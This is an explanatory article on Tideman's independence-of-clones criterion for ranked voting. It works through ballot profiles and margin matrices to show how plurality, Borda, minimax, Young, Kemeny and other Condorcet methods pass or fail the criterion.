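# Independence of clones: Tideman's voting criterion and how ranked pairs, the Schulze method and other Condorcet methods fare against it

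## Ranked ballots, pairwise majorities and vote splitting

A voting method satisfies independence of clones if adding or removing a near-copy of a candidate never changes which side wins. Nicolaus Tideman, an economist at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, proposed the criterion in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (1987). Candidates are clones if no voter ranks anyone else between them or level with any of them. Similar candidates hurt each other by running together under plurality voting, but they can help each other under the Borda count. Tideman wanted a method with neither fault, and he introduced ranked pairs in the same article. Ranked pairs compares candidates two at a time, as does the Schulze method, which Markus Schulze published in 2010. Some methods of this kind satisfy the criterion and others, less obviously, do not.

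### Comparing candidates two at a time

Methods of this kind need ranked ballots, on which each voter lists the candidates in order of preference. Voting theorists call the full list of voters' rankings in one election a profile. Here is one with 100 voters and three candidates, from Green-Armytage's *Voting methods*, a glossary of the field:

| Ranking | Number of voters |
|---|---|
| A over B over C | 49 |
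| B over A over C | 24 |
| B over C over A | 24 |
| C over B over A | 3 |

The head-to-head result between A and B depends only on how many voters rank each above the other, regardless of where they place C. The 49 voters in the top row prefer A and the other 24 + 24 + 3 = 51 prefer B, so B beats A by 51 to 49. By the same count, A beats C by 73 to 27, and B beats C by 97 to 3.

The margin of one candidate over another is the number of voters who prefer the first to the second, minus the number who prefer the second to the first. B's margin over A is 51 − 49 = 2. A table of the margins for all pairs is the margin matrix, which Tideman calls the "matrix of majorities". Each row shows how one candidate fares against the candidates named at the top:

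| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −2 | 46 |
| **B** | 2 | 0 | 94 |
| **C** | −46 | −94 | 0 |

Every number appears twice, once with its sign reversed, so three candidates give three separate margins and ten give 45. A method is margin-based if its result depends only on this table.

B's row contains only wins, so B is the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other candidate head to head. The term comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician who held that such a candidate ought to be elected. A method is Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, is not Condorcet-consistent. In this profile A has 49 first places, B has 48 and C has 3, so A wins although a majority prefers B to A.

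An election may have no Condorcet winner. Suppose that 35 voters rank A over B over C, 33 rank B over C over A, and 32 rank C over A over B. Then A beats B by 67 to 33, B beats C by 68 to 32, and C beats A by 65 to 35. These majorities form a cycle, called a majority cycle, even though each voter's own ranking is consistent. Whoever wins, about two thirds of the voters prefer one particular other candidate to the winner.

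Condorcet-consistent methods can differ only when there is no Condorcet winner, as here. One natural way to resolve a cycle is to ignore its weakest defeat. Here that is C's win over A, which has a margin of 30, compared with 34 and 36 for the other two. Without that defeat, A is unbeaten and wins. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method both elect A, and so does minimax, which elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. These three methods always agree when there are three candidates and no equal margins, but they can disagree when there are four or more candidates.

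Which defeat counts as weakest can depend on how strength is measured. Some versions of these methods count only the votes on the winning side of each contest, rather than the margin. This makes no difference if every voter ranks every candidate, because the two sides then add up to the whole electorate, but it can matter when voters leave candidates unranked. In another of Green-Armytage's profiles, A beats C by 45 to 43, C beats B by 29 to 26, and B beats A by 55 to 45. By margins, A's win over C is the weakest, and dropping it elects C. By winning votes, C's win over B is the weakest, and dropping it elects B.

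*BallotRank* (2026), which proposes a new method for settling cycles, examines 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and finds a Condorcet winner in all but two. Among 22,309 polls from a free online voting service, only 73.62 percent had a Condorcet winner. The online figure probably overstates how common cycles are, because small polls can easily produce exact head-to-head ties, which can also leave a poll without a Condorcet winner. For public elections, the figures suggest that the choice among Condorcet methods would seldom change a result. However, the candidates in those elections decided to run under the rules then in force, so we cannot tell from these elections which clones or other candidates would have entered if a different rule had rewarded extra candidates.

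Three other properties are often used to compare these methods. A method is monotonic if ranking a winner higher, with nothing else changed, never makes that candidate lose. It is resolvable if adding one suitable ballot can make any candidate tied for first the sole winner. It is anonymous if the result does not depend on which voter cast which ballot.

Anonymity is hard to object to, and ordinary methods have it. The other two are easier to lose than they look. Instant-runoff voting eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, passes those ballots to their next choices, and repeats until someone has a majority. Take this profile, again from Green-Armytage:

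| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 38 | A, B, C |
| 5 | A, C, B |
| 5 | C, A, B |
| 9 | B, A, C |
| 18 | B, C, A |
| 25 | C, B, A |

A has 43 first places, C has 30 and B has 27. B is eliminated, and A beats C by 52 to 48. Now suppose the five voters who rank C first and A second move A to the top. A then has 48 first places, B has 27 and C has 25. This time C is eliminated, all 25 of its ballots pass to B, and B beats A by 52 to 48, so A loses because five voters ranked it higher.

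Resolvability rules out treating every cycle as a tie. The smallest margin in the cycle above was 30 votes, so a single extra ballot could not break the cycle.

### How similar candidates hurt and help each other

Tideman opens with a school election. When he was 12, he and a girl named Michelle were nominated for class treasurer. He made a quick calculation and nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. Tideman became treasurer with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

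This is vote splitting. The children never wrote down their second choices, but suppose, as Tideman does, that Charlotte's voters would all have ranked Michelle second and Michelle's voters would all have ranked Charlotte second. Then 23 of the 36 voters preferred either girl to Tideman, and without Charlotte on the ballot, Michelle would have beaten him by 23 to 13. Charlotte had nothing to gain from entering, and her entry could make her friend lose, which made the trick attractive to a third party.

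Political parties guard against such splits by each nominating one candidate before the election, but Tideman points out that the full electorate then never gets to choose among the similar candidates. Votes can still split when a party fails to stop its members from running against its nominee. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2022) begins with Oregon's 1934 race for governor, which resembles the school election on a larger scale. Charles Martin, the Democrat, won with 116,677 votes. Peter Zimmerman, a Republican state senator running as an independent, received 95,519, and Joe Dunne, the official Republican nominee, received 86,923. Together the two losers received about 60 percent of the vote.

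That was a real division of the non-Democratic vote, but it is harder to say whether it kept either man from becoming governor. If Dunne had withdrawn and his supporters had still voted for one of the other two, Zimmerman would have needed about 62 percent of them to overtake Martin. If Zimmerman had withdrawn, Dunne would have needed about 66 percent of Zimmerman's. Both figures are plausible if voters saw the race as two Republicans against a Democrat, but some may have seen it differently. *The Oregon Commonwealth Federation* (Herzig 1963), a history thesis, recounts that Zimmerman was a progressive and an officer of the State Grange, the largest farmers' organisation in Oregon. The State Federation of Labor endorsed him. Martin campaigned as a supporter of Roosevelt's New Deal, so a trade unionist who voted for Zimmerman could easily have preferred Martin to Dunne, the regular Republican.

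The ballots cannot show whether Zimmerman and Dunne were clones, because each carried a single name. The two were clones only if no voter ranked Martin between them, so a single voter with the order Zimmerman, Martin, Dunne would break the condition. Plurality elections in general provide no way to check this, as Tideman notes, so claims about spoilers in them rest on guesses about voters' second choices, though some of those guesses are very good.

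The Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, has the opposite fault. On each ballot, a candidate earns one point for every rival ranked lower, and the highest total wins. *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (2025) includes an example with 100 voters and, at first, two candidates, *a* and *b*. In this example, 62 voters rank *a* above *b* and 38 rank *b* above *a*, so *a* wins by 62 points to 38.

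Now a third candidate enters, b2, whom every voter ranks immediately below b. The 62 voters have the order a, b, b2, and the 38 have b, b2, a. The new scores are:

| Candidate | Points from the 62 voters | Points from the 38 voters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 124 | 0 | 124 |
| b | 62 | 76 | 138 |
| b2 | 0 | 38 | 38 |

So b wins, although no voter has changed their mind about a and b. Adding b2 gives b an extra point on all 100 ballots, since everyone ranks b above b2, but gives a an extra point only on the 62 ballots that rank a above both. The 38-point difference exceeds b's original deficit of 24.

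Each further copy ranked below b would add another 38 points to the gap. Even a small minority can win by nominating enough copies, provided that every voter ranks b above all the copies and a's supporters do not respond with copies of their own. If only 10 voters in 100 preferred b to a, b would win with nine copies, by 910 points to 900.

The trick depends on that order. If b and b2 were equally popular, with half the voters in each camp putting one first and half the other, a would win with 124 points to 88 for each clone. Berker and colleagues call the Borda count "clone-positive", meaning that clones raise a candidate's chances, and plurality "clone-negative". *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* applies the first label only to this particular profile, which is safer, because in other profiles a clone can lower a candidate's Borda score. Tideman describes the dependable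 case, in which everybody ranks the copy just below the original. Someone planning to exploit the Borda count would therefore look for a slightly inferior imitation of their own candidate, whereas under plurality they would look for a good imitation of the opponent.

Head-to-head comparison resolves both examples. In the Borda case, a beats b by 62 to 38 and beats b2 by the same score, so a is the Condorcet winner with or without the newcomer. On the rankings that Tideman supposes for the school election, Michelle and Charlotte each beat him by 23 to 13, and whichever girl beats the other is the Condorcet winner. Adding a second clone can change which clone wins, but it cannot make the other side win as long as one clone beats the other. Three clones, however, can beat one another in a cycle, as A, B and C did above. A side that would have won easily with one candidate then has no Condorcet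 winner, and the result depends on how the method treats the defeats among the clones.

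## Tideman's definition of clones and of independence from them

Tideman's 1987 article defines clones and specifies what must stay the same when one of them leaves the ballot. We need both definitions to tell whether a method lets a cycle among clones make the other side win. A set of clones has at least two members but does not include every candidate, and no voter ranks an outsider between two clones or level with any of them. Each voter may rank the clones in any order.

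### Finding the clones in a profile

With three candidates and no tied rankings, two candidates are clones exactly when every voter ranks the third either first or last. Green-Armytage's first profile, which has 100 ballots, contains no clones because each candidate is ranked second on some of them. C is second on the 24 ballots with the order B, C, A, A is second on the 24 with the order B, A, C, and B is second on the other 52. If the B, C, A voters moved C to the bottom, C would be last on 97 ballots and first on 3, so A and B would be clones.

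With enough candidates, one clone set can contain another. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2011), in *Clone Structures in Voters' Preferences*, give an example with three voters, whose rankings are a, b, c, d; b, d, c, a; and a, b, d, c. Candidates c and d are next to each other on every ballot, so they are clones. Candidate b is always directly above them, so b, c and d also form a clone set. For example, c and d could be two wings of a party and b its ally.

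Clone sets can also overlap without either containing the other. *Independence of clone alternatives*, a page on the voting-methods wiki Electowiki, gives an example with two voters, one who ranks the candidates a, b, c and one who ranks them c, b, a. Neither voter ranks c between a and b, so a and b are clones. Neither ranks a between b and c, so b and c are clones too. But both rank b between a and c, so a and c are not clones. Two candidates can therefore each be a clone of a third without being clones of each other, which could not happen if being clones were like belonging to the same party.

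Elkind and colleagues proved that when two clone sets partly overlap, their union, their intersection and the part of each outside the other are also clone sets. For this to hold without exceptions, they count single candidates and the full set of candidates as clone sets, which Tideman does not. The members of a clone set must occupy consecutive places on every ballot. A ballot ranking ten candidates has 55 runs of consecutive places, so there can be at most 55 clone sets, or 44 under Tideman's definition. An election has this many clone sets when all voters submit the same ranking.

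### The two conditions

Tideman calls a voting method independent of clones if it meets two conditions whenever one member of a clone set is removed from the ballot. First, a member of the set wins after the removal if and only if a member won before it. Second, a candidate outside the set wins after the removal if and only if that candidate won before it.

Read word for word, the condition on members is too strong. It applies to each clone separately, so it would make all of them win whenever one does. Tideman cannot have meant this, because elsewhere in the article he accepts that one of two clones may replace the other as winner. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, removed the ambiguity. They write A for the agenda, meaning the candidates on the ballot, s for the profile, and V(A, s) for the set of winners, which has more than one member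 if there is a tie. A\x is the agenda without candidate x, and s\x is the profile with x struck from every ranking. If C is a clone set and x is one of its members, the two conditions are:

- Clone choice: some member of C is in V(A, s) if and only if some member of C other than x is in V(A\x, s\x).
- Non-clone choice: a candidate y outside C is in V(A, s) if and only if y is in V(A\x, s\x).

The Borda example violates both conditions, because removing b2 changes the winner from one of the clones to a, which is outside the clone set. Conversely, adding b2 changes the winner from a to a clone.

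If a method always produced a single winner, the condition on non-clones would be enough. If a clone won, no outsider could win after the deletion, so one of the remaining clones would have to win. The condition on clones is needed for ties, since a clone that shared first place with an outsider might otherwise drop out of the tie. That condition alone would not be enough, because adding a clone can change the winner from one outsider to another. Electowiki calls this "crowding", to distinguish it from the vote splitting in the school election and the "teaming" that helps b under the Borda count.

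These conditions remain consistent when clone sets overlap, but they become more demanding. If a method treats all voters and all candidates alike, a two-candidate election with one vote each is a tie. In the two-voter profile above, removing a as a clone of b leaves b and c tied, so c must be among the winners of the full election. Removing c as a clone of b instead shows in the same way that a must be a winner. The criterion therefore requires a and c to tie, but leaves open whether b joins them.

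Whether a method meets the criterion also depends on how it breaks ties. Electowiki states the criterion in terms of each outsider's chance of winning, and compares two lotteries on the same two ballots. Random ballot elects the first choice of a voter drawn by lot, so a and c each have a one-half chance whether or not b runs. Random pair draws two candidates by lot and elects the one the majority prefers, tossing a coin if they are level. Every pair here is level, so adding b lowers the chances of a and c from a half to a third each, and random pair fails. An equal-chance draw among tied candidates also fails, because a side with two clones in the tie has two chances of being drawn. Tideman avoids this by picking a voter at random and electing the tied candidate whom that voter ranks highest.

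The criterion assumes that deleting a candidate leaves the rest of each ballot unchanged, so it does not cover voters who change their minds about the others when a new candidate enters.

Independence of clones also does not determine which clone wins. Suppose 52 voters rank x, y, z and 48 rank z, x, y. Then x and y are clones, and all 100 voters prefer x to y. A method that elected y would still meet both conditions in this profile, because a clone wins before and after either clone is deleted. Another criterion is needed to rule out that result, such as composition consistency, which is stricter and requires the method to elect the best clone of the best clone set.

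### Closeness in a shared space

Tideman calls such candidates clones because of a spatial picture of elections. Each candidate has a location in a space of attributes, which could be as simple as a line from left to right, and voters prefer candidates who are nearer to their own position. If all voters see two candidates at the same point, nobody has a reason to rank a third between them. Zavist and Tideman write that, on this picture, one would expect a good method not to let the location of the winner depend on how many candidates stand at each location. They accept that if x deserves to win and is unavailable, the clone y should win even if every voter thinks y the worse of the two, which may seem harsh. In the 52–48 profile this is easy to accept, since y beats z by the same score as x does.

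The converse fails, because voters may never separate candidates who stand well apart. Put x at 0, y at 40 and z at 100 on a line, with three voters:

| Voter's position | Distance to x | Distance to y | Distance to z | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 90 | x, y, z |
| 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 | y, x, z |
| 90 | 90 | 50 | 10 | z, y, x |

No voter ranks z between x and y, so x and y are clones, although they are 40 units apart. A fourth voter anywhere between 50 and 70 would rank the candidates y, z, x, so x and y are clones only because no voter is there. Zavist and Tideman point out more generally that, for any three candidates at different locations, each would be ranked between the other two by some possible voter. In a large electorate such voters probably exist. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, considers exact clones unlikely in large political elections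 for a similar reason, since some voters always have unconventional preferences.

Clones can stand at opposite ends of the line. Suppose that L stands at 0 and R at 100, with two moderates, M at 45 and N at 55, and that every voter's position lies between 30 and 70. All the voters rank both moderates above both extremists, so L and R are clones by the definition. M and N are clones too, and they are close together. The definition can therefore group candidates who have nothing in common except their distance from the voters. It can also miss candidates who belong together, such as members of an alliance whom some voters don't rank next to each other. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances*, by Pierczyński and Szufa, drops the assumption that voters rank allies consecutively.

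Zavist and Tideman acknowledge that voters might fail to separate distant candidates only because nobody happened to have the necessary preferences. They argue that the name "clones" is still reasonable, because such ballots are "consistent with the hypothesis" that the candidates are arbitrarily close.

That argument justifies the word "clone" better than it justifies the criterion. It gives no reason to treat L and R as one candidate if they are plainly not alike. A better argument, which does not need the spatial picture, is that when x and y are clones, the voters who prefer x to an outsider z are exactly the voters who prefer y to z. The ballots therefore support the same verdict on x against z as on y against z, whatever x and y stand for.

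Not everybody would accept that nothing else on the ballots matters. Borda's rationale for his count, as Tideman reports it, was that every candidate ranked below someone adds equally to the estimate of that person's merit. On this reasoning, one could object that being ranked above a very different candidate is good evidence of merit, while being ranked above a near-copy is poor evidence, and that the criterion discards both. The objection has some force, but we cannot tell from rankings alone which kind of rival a candidate was ranked above, so a method that counted the good evidence would also count the nominated copies.

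### A weaker form of consistency

Zavist and Tideman also present the criterion as a weaker form of choice consistency across agendas. In an election with one winner, choice consistency means that removing a losing candidate never changes the result. Voting theorists often call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kenneth Arrow's better-known condition of that name is related but different. It applies to a fixed list of candidates and requires that the collective ranking of any two not depend on where voters place the others.

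Because of majority cycles, no ranking method that follows the majority when only two candidates stand can be fully consistent. In the earlier cycle, where A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, removing a particular loser changes the winner whichever candidate the method elects. If it elects A, removing B makes C the winner. If it elects B, removing C makes A the winner. If it elects C, removing A makes B the winner.

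Under range voting, a rating method, each voter gives every candidate a score and the highest total wins, so removing a loser does not change the winner as long as voters keep their scores the same. With two candidates, however, a minority with strong feelings can outvote a lukewarm majority. According to Electowiki, voters may well adjust their scores to the candidates running, for instance by always giving their least favourite the minimum, and removing a loser can then change the winner.

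The argument from cycles does not apply to independence of clones, because the criterion covers only deletions of clones. When the only three candidates in a race form a cycle, no two of them are clones. If two were, the third would beat both or lose to both, by the same score, but in a cycle each candidate wins one contest and loses the other. The criterion therefore requires nothing of a method in that election.

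Instant-runoff voting meets the remaining requirement. Tideman points out that when it eliminates a clone, that candidate's ballots pass to other clones as long as any are left. Once a single clone remains, it holds the same votes it would have held if the others had never stood. How the clones divide their support never affects the non-clones' totals. But instant-runoff voting is neither Condorcet-consistent nor monotonic, so Tideman kept looking for another method.

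### Who had the idea first

Tideman credits two papers that others wrote while he was working on his. In 1984 A. Chaudhuri and D. Roy, in a paper from Hooghly Mohsin College in West Bengal, defined a "party or ideological group" exactly as he defines clones. They reported some results without proofs, and their two "no gain no loss nonproliferation criteria" correspond to his two conditions. Thomas Zavist's *Toward Consensus* (1986) is mainly about approval voting, in which voters may vote for as many candidates as they like. Zavist defined "adjacent candidates" and "adjacency preservation", which match clones and independence of clones, but only for pairs of candidates. His paper also contains a "sequential function" that corresponds to the ranked pairs procedure, so he seems to have reached the method independently before he and Tideman wrote together. Tideman's contribution included naming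 the criterion and systematically checking 13 existing methods against it.

The structure of a clone set was described before Tideman defined clones. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's *Mathematical Models in the Social Sciences* (1962) defines a "segment" of a ranking as a set of elements such that every element outside the set ranks either ahead of all of them or behind all of them. Zavist and Tideman note that a clone set is a group of two or more candidates that forms a segment of every voter's ranking.

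### Ballots with ties

Tideman's ban on ties between a clone and an outsider has no effect when every voter ranks every candidate strictly. It matters when voters can leave candidates out, because theorists usually treat unranked candidates as tied for last place. Suppose b and b2 are clones in a race with a and d, and a new voter ranks only a. That ballot ties b and b2 with d, so under the 1987 definition b and b2 are no longer clones, even though the voter made no distinction between b and b2.

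Later authors fixed this by allowing such ties as long as they include the whole group. Delemazure and Peters (2024), in *Generalizing Instant Runoff Voting to Allow Indifferences*, require each voter to rank each outsider above all members of the set, below all of them, or level with all of them. They describe their definition as equivalent to Schulze's and to the one Holliday and Pacuit (2020) give in *Split Cycle*. Zavist and Tideman's formal definition is also the same without its clause forbidding ties with outsiders. Allowing these ties makes more groups count as clone sets, so the criterion becomes harder to satisfy.

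Some methods pass the old version and fail the new one. One way to adapt instant-runoff voting to tied rankings is to divide each ballot equally among the candidates at its top. The following 15 ballots reproduce the totals in Delemazure and Peters' counterexample to that method:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 9 | a, c and c2 level, then b |
| 4 | b, then a, then c and c2 level |
| 2 | c and c2 level, then a, then b |

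Here candidate a starts with 9 ÷ 3 = 3 votes, and b, c and c2 have 4 each. Candidate a is eliminated first, then b, so c or c2 wins. Without c2, a's share of the nine ballots rises to 4.5, against 4 for b and 6.5 for c. Now b is eliminated, its four ballots pass to a, and a beats c by 8.5 to 6.5. This is not a failure under the 1987 definition, because nine voters rank a level with c and c2, so c and c2 are not clones. Delemazure and Peters recommend instead giving one full vote to every candidate at the top of a ballot. Then a wins whether or not c2 stands.

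Even under the wider definition, a single ballot can break up a pair of clones if voters may rank only one candidate. If the new voter in the example of b and b2 ranks only b, that ballot places b above a but leaves b2 tied with a, so b and b2 are no longer clones under any of these definitions.

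## Counterexamples: Condorcet methods that fail the criterion

Independence of clones must hold for every possible profile, so a method fails if deleting a clone changes the winning side in even one profile. A counterexample does not show how often the failure would occur in practice.

A Condorcet-consistent method can fail the criterion only if at least one of the two elections, before or after the deletion, has no Condorcet winner. Suppose both have one. If the original Condorcet winner is outside the clone set, that candidate still beats everyone else after the deletion. If the original winner is a clone, every clone beats every outsider, because clones have the same margins against outsiders, so the new winner must also be a clone. Counterexamples therefore need a majority cycle or an exact head-to-head tie.

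How much a failure matters depends partly on how easily somebody can add a clone. *On the Axiomatic Characterization of Runoff Voting Rules* (Freeman, Brill and Conitzer, 2014) suggests that this may be hard in a political election, where there may be nobody both willing and able to copy a charismatic, well-known candidate. It is easy on the internet, where one person can create a second identity. Clones can also arise by accident when the options are plans. In the paper's example, a robot can either put on rain boots and cross a stream or walk to a bridge, and the voters are algorithms that rank the plans by time or by the risk of getting wet. If "left boot first" and "right boot first" count as separate plans, they are clones.

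### A survey of thirteen methods

Tideman checked 13 existing methods for four properties. Eight of the methods are Condorcet-consistent, and the table gives his results for the other three properties:

| Method | Monotonic | Resolvable | Independent of clones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz set | yes | no | yes |
| Black | yes | yes | no |
| Kemeny | yes | yes | no |
| Copeland | yes | no | no |
| Simplified Dodgson | yes | yes | no |
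| Nanson | no | yes | no |
| Minimax | yes | yes | no |
| Young | yes | yes | no |

Of the Condorcet-consistent methods, only the Schwartz set passes, but it declares a tie whenever there is a cycle at the top. Of the five methods that are not Condorcet-consistent, instant-runoff voting passes, while plurality, approval voting, the Borda count and the Coombs method fail. The Coombs method works like instant-runoff voting but eliminates the candidate with the most last places. No method in the survey had all four properties.

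### Five methods that fail on the same ballots

Tideman used one profile of 48 voters against five of the Condorcet-consistent methods:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 9 | v, w, x, y, z |
| 8 | w, v, x, z, y |
| 15 | x, z, y, w, v |
| 16 | y, z, v, w, x |

Candidates v and w are next to each other on every ballot, and so are y and z, so there are two pairs of clones. The margin matrix is:

| | x | y | z | v | w |
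|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x** | 0 | 16 | 16 | −18 | −18 |
| **y** | −16 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| **z** | −16 | −2 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| **v** | 18 | −14 | −14 | 0 | 2 |
| **w** | 18 | −14 | −14 | −2 | 0 |

This is a cycle of three sides. Both v and w beat x by 18, x beats both y and z by 16, and y and z each beat v and w by 14. If each side had only one candidate, the weakest defeat would be y's win over v. Four of the five methods would then elect v, and Copeland's would declare a three-way tie. With all five candidates standing, every one of the five methods elects y. The results with different clones missing are:

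| Method | All five stand | Without w | Without z | Without w and z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | y | x | y | v |
| Nanson | y | x | y | v |
| Copeland | y | x and y tie | v and y tie | v, x and y tie |
| Simplified Dodgson | y | y | v | v |
| Kemeny | y | x | y | v |

Black's method, from the economist Duncan Black, elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. A candidate's row sum in the margin matrix is a version of the Borda score. Here y has 14, z has 10, x has −4, v has −8 and w has −12. Deleting w removes −18 from x's row and 14 from y's, so x now has 14 and y has 0. Neither x nor y is a clone of w, so this is what Electowiki calls crowding.

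Nanson's method repeatedly eliminates every candidate whose Borda score is below average, recalculating the scores after each round. When a candidate's score is the sum of its pairwise margins, the average is always zero, because each margin is added to one candidate's score and subtracted from another's. With all five candidates, the method eliminates v, w and x in the same round, and y then beats z. Without w, it eliminates v and z, and x then beats y.

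Copeland's method elects the candidate who beats the most opponents. When all the candidates run, y beats three opponents and nobody else beats more than two. Removing w leaves x and y tied for first, with two wins each. This violates the condition on non-clones, because x becomes one of the winners.

Dodgson's rule is named after Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll), who used the idea to criticise other methods but, according to Tideman, did not propose it. It elects the candidate who would need the fewest swaps of neighbouring names on the ballots to become the Condorcet winner. Tideman tested a simpler version, which elects the candidate whose defeats have the smallest total margin. In this profile y wins with a total of 16, from its single defeat by x, while v has a total of 28, from its defeats by y and y's clone z. Without z, v's total falls to 14 and v wins.

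Kemeny's method scores every possible ranking of the candidates by adding up each candidate's margins over everyone ranked lower, and the candidate at the top of the highest-scoring ranking wins. Tideman calls it the Condorcet rule, following H. Peyton Young's reconstruction of what Condorcet meant, and notes that John Kemeny proposed it independently. Because of the cycle, every ranking must contradict some majorities, and the best ranking is the one whose contradicted margins have the smallest total. Putting y and z at the top contradicts only x's two wins over them, which total 32. Putting v and w at the top contradicts four wins of 14 each, or 56, and putting x at the top contradicts 36, so y wins. With only one candidate in place of each pair of clones, the totals are 16 for y, 14 for v and 18 for x, so v wins. Adding the clones changes v's total from the smallest to the largest.

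Tideman deletes w and z together in the Kemeny example, although the criterion concerns one deletion at a time. Deleting w alone is enough to show the failure, because x then wins with the lowest score, 18.

The newer method that *BallotRank* proposes for settling cycles also fails the criterion on a profile of 19 voters and four candidates, when a clone is added that everybody ranks just above the original.

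### Minimax, Young's rule and sets of three clones

Minimax does not fail on these ballots. It elects v or w whichever clones stand, because it looks only at the size of each candidate's worst defeat and so gains nothing from counting the same defeat twice. Minimax was popular for a long time, as Schulze recounts, because it tries to keep the number of overruled voters small. To make it fail, Tideman needed three clones in a cycle, which he built with 27 voters:

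| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | w, x, y, z |
| 5 | x, y, w, z |
| 4 | y, w, x, z |
| 5 | z, w, x, y |
| 4 | z, x, y, w |
| 3 | z, y, w, x |

Every voter ranks z either first or last, so w, x and y are clones. The margins are:

| | z | w | x | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **z** | 0 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| **w** | 3 | 0 | 9 | −5 |
| **x** | 3 | −9 | 0 | 13 |
| **y** | 3 | 5 | −13 | 0 |

Fifteen voters rank z last and 12 rank z first, so z loses to each of the clones w, x and y by 3. But w beats x by 9, x beats y by 13 and y beats w by 5, so each clone's worst defeat is larger than z's, and minimax elects z. If any clone withdraws, one of the remaining clones becomes the Condorcet winner and is elected instead of z. This is x if w withdraws, y if x withdraws and w if y withdraws.

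Young's rule fails on the same ballots. It elects the candidate who can be made the Condorcet winner by discarding the fewest ballots. To make z the Condorcet winner, we must discard four of the 15 ballots that rank z last, which leaves 23. To make w the Condorcet winner, we must discard at least six ballots that rank y above w, which leaves at most 21. Even fewer ballots remain for x and y, so z wins. Without w, x is the Condorcet winner on all 27 ballots and wins instead.

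Two clones cannot make minimax fail the criterion. A second clone has the same margins against outsiders as the first, so adding it to the margin matrix introduces only one new result, the contest between the two clones. At least one of them does not lose that contest, so its worst defeat is the same as if it had run alone. The outsiders' worst defeats do not change either, because each outsider has the same margin against both clones. A similar argument applies to Young's rule. The argument also works for larger clone sets as long as some clone is unbeaten by the others, both before and after a clone is deleted. Minimax therefore fails only when there is a majority cycle among the clones, and Tideman considered the profiles that cause failures extremely improbable.

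Darlington (2016), in *Minimax Is the Best Electoral System After All*, accepts that minimax fails the criterion but argues that the criterion is at fault. In his example, mayoral candidates A, B and C each favour a different site for a new park, while a fourth, D, wants further study. Of 605 voters, 303 want a decision now and rank D last, and the other 302 rank D first. A beats B by 201 votes, B beats C by 203, C beats A by 201, and each of them beats D by one vote. D wins under minimax, Young's rule and Dodgson's original rule, but under none of the other 18 methods Darlington considers. If A, B or C withdrew, one of the other two would be the Condorcet winner, so the example also shows that Dodgson's original rule fails the criterion.

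Darlington argues that D ought to win. If one voter moved D from last place to first, D would be the Condorcet winner, whereas any other candidate would need more than 100 voters to change their minds. This is persuasive when D is one vote short of a majority, but minimax can also elect an outsider who is much further from one. Suppose there are ten clones and 100 voters, in ten groups of ten. Every group ranks the clones in the same circular order, but each group starts at a different clone. Each clone then loses to the one before it in the circle by 90 to 10, a margin of 80. If 89 voters rank an outsider z below all the clones and 11 rank z above them, z loses to every clone by 78, and minimax elects z. To become the Condorcet winner, z would need 40 voters to change their minds and a clone would need 41. I would not expect many people to accept that difference as a reason to elect a candidate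 whom 89 percent of voters rank last.

Darlington also objects to the definition of clones. In the 27-voter example, the clones beat one another by 19, 33 and 48 percent of the electorate, which he thinks could not happen if voters saw them as similar. He suggests that candidates should count as clones only if the margins between them are smaller than any margin between one of them and an outsider. But a margin measures how many voters prefer one candidate to another, not how strongly they prefer them. If everybody considers b2 a slightly worse version of b, the margin between them is 100 percent of the electorate. This happened in the Borda example, where b lost to a by only 24 votes in 100. Under Darlington's definition, b and b2 would not be clones, so the most dependable way to exploit the Borda count would no longer violate the criterion.

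The objection does give a reason to expect few cycles with large margins among nearly identical candidates. Tideman suggested that the simplicity of minimax might be worth the small sacrifice for all but the most sophisticated electorates. According to Darlington, Tideman's 2006 book places minimax in the highest of five tiers, alongside ranked pairs and the Schulze method.

### Three patches

In the 27-voter example z loses to everybody, so one might try to repair minimax by applying it only to the Schwartz set, which leaves z out. It would then elect w, whose defeat by 5 is the smallest among the clones. Tideman shows with another 27 ballots that this is not enough:

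| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 7 | v, w, x, y, z |
| 3 | z, y, v, w, x |
| 6 | y, z, w, x, v |
| 3 | w, x, v, z, y |
| 5 | z, x, v, w, y |
| 3 | y, x, v, w, z |

Here v, w and x are clones, and the margins are:

| | y | z | v | w | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y** | 0 | 5 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| **z** | −5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **v** | 3 | −1 | 0 | 9 | −7 |
| **w** | 3 | −1 | −9 | 0 | 11 |
| **x** | 3 | −1 | 7 | −11 | 0 |

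Each clone beats y by 3 votes, y beats z by 5, and z beats each clone by 1. This second cycle puts all five candidates in the Schwartz set, so restricting minimax to that set does not change the result. The clones' worst defeats are 7, 9 and 11, all by other clones, and y wins because its worst defeat is only 3. If v withdraws, w beats x and loses only to z, by one vote, so w wins. Tideman concludes that the depth of a cycle among clones must not affect the choice between a clone and an outsider.

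Another possible repair is to look for clones before counting, hold a contest within each clone set, keep only the winner, and then apply any voting method. This technically satisfies the criterion, but Tideman rejects it for lack of "coherence". He pictures every possible election as a point in a space, located by the share of voters who submit each ranking. A voting method divides this space into regions, one for each winner. Looking for clones first gives the regions "ragged edges", because the result changes abruptly where a set of candidates stops being clones.

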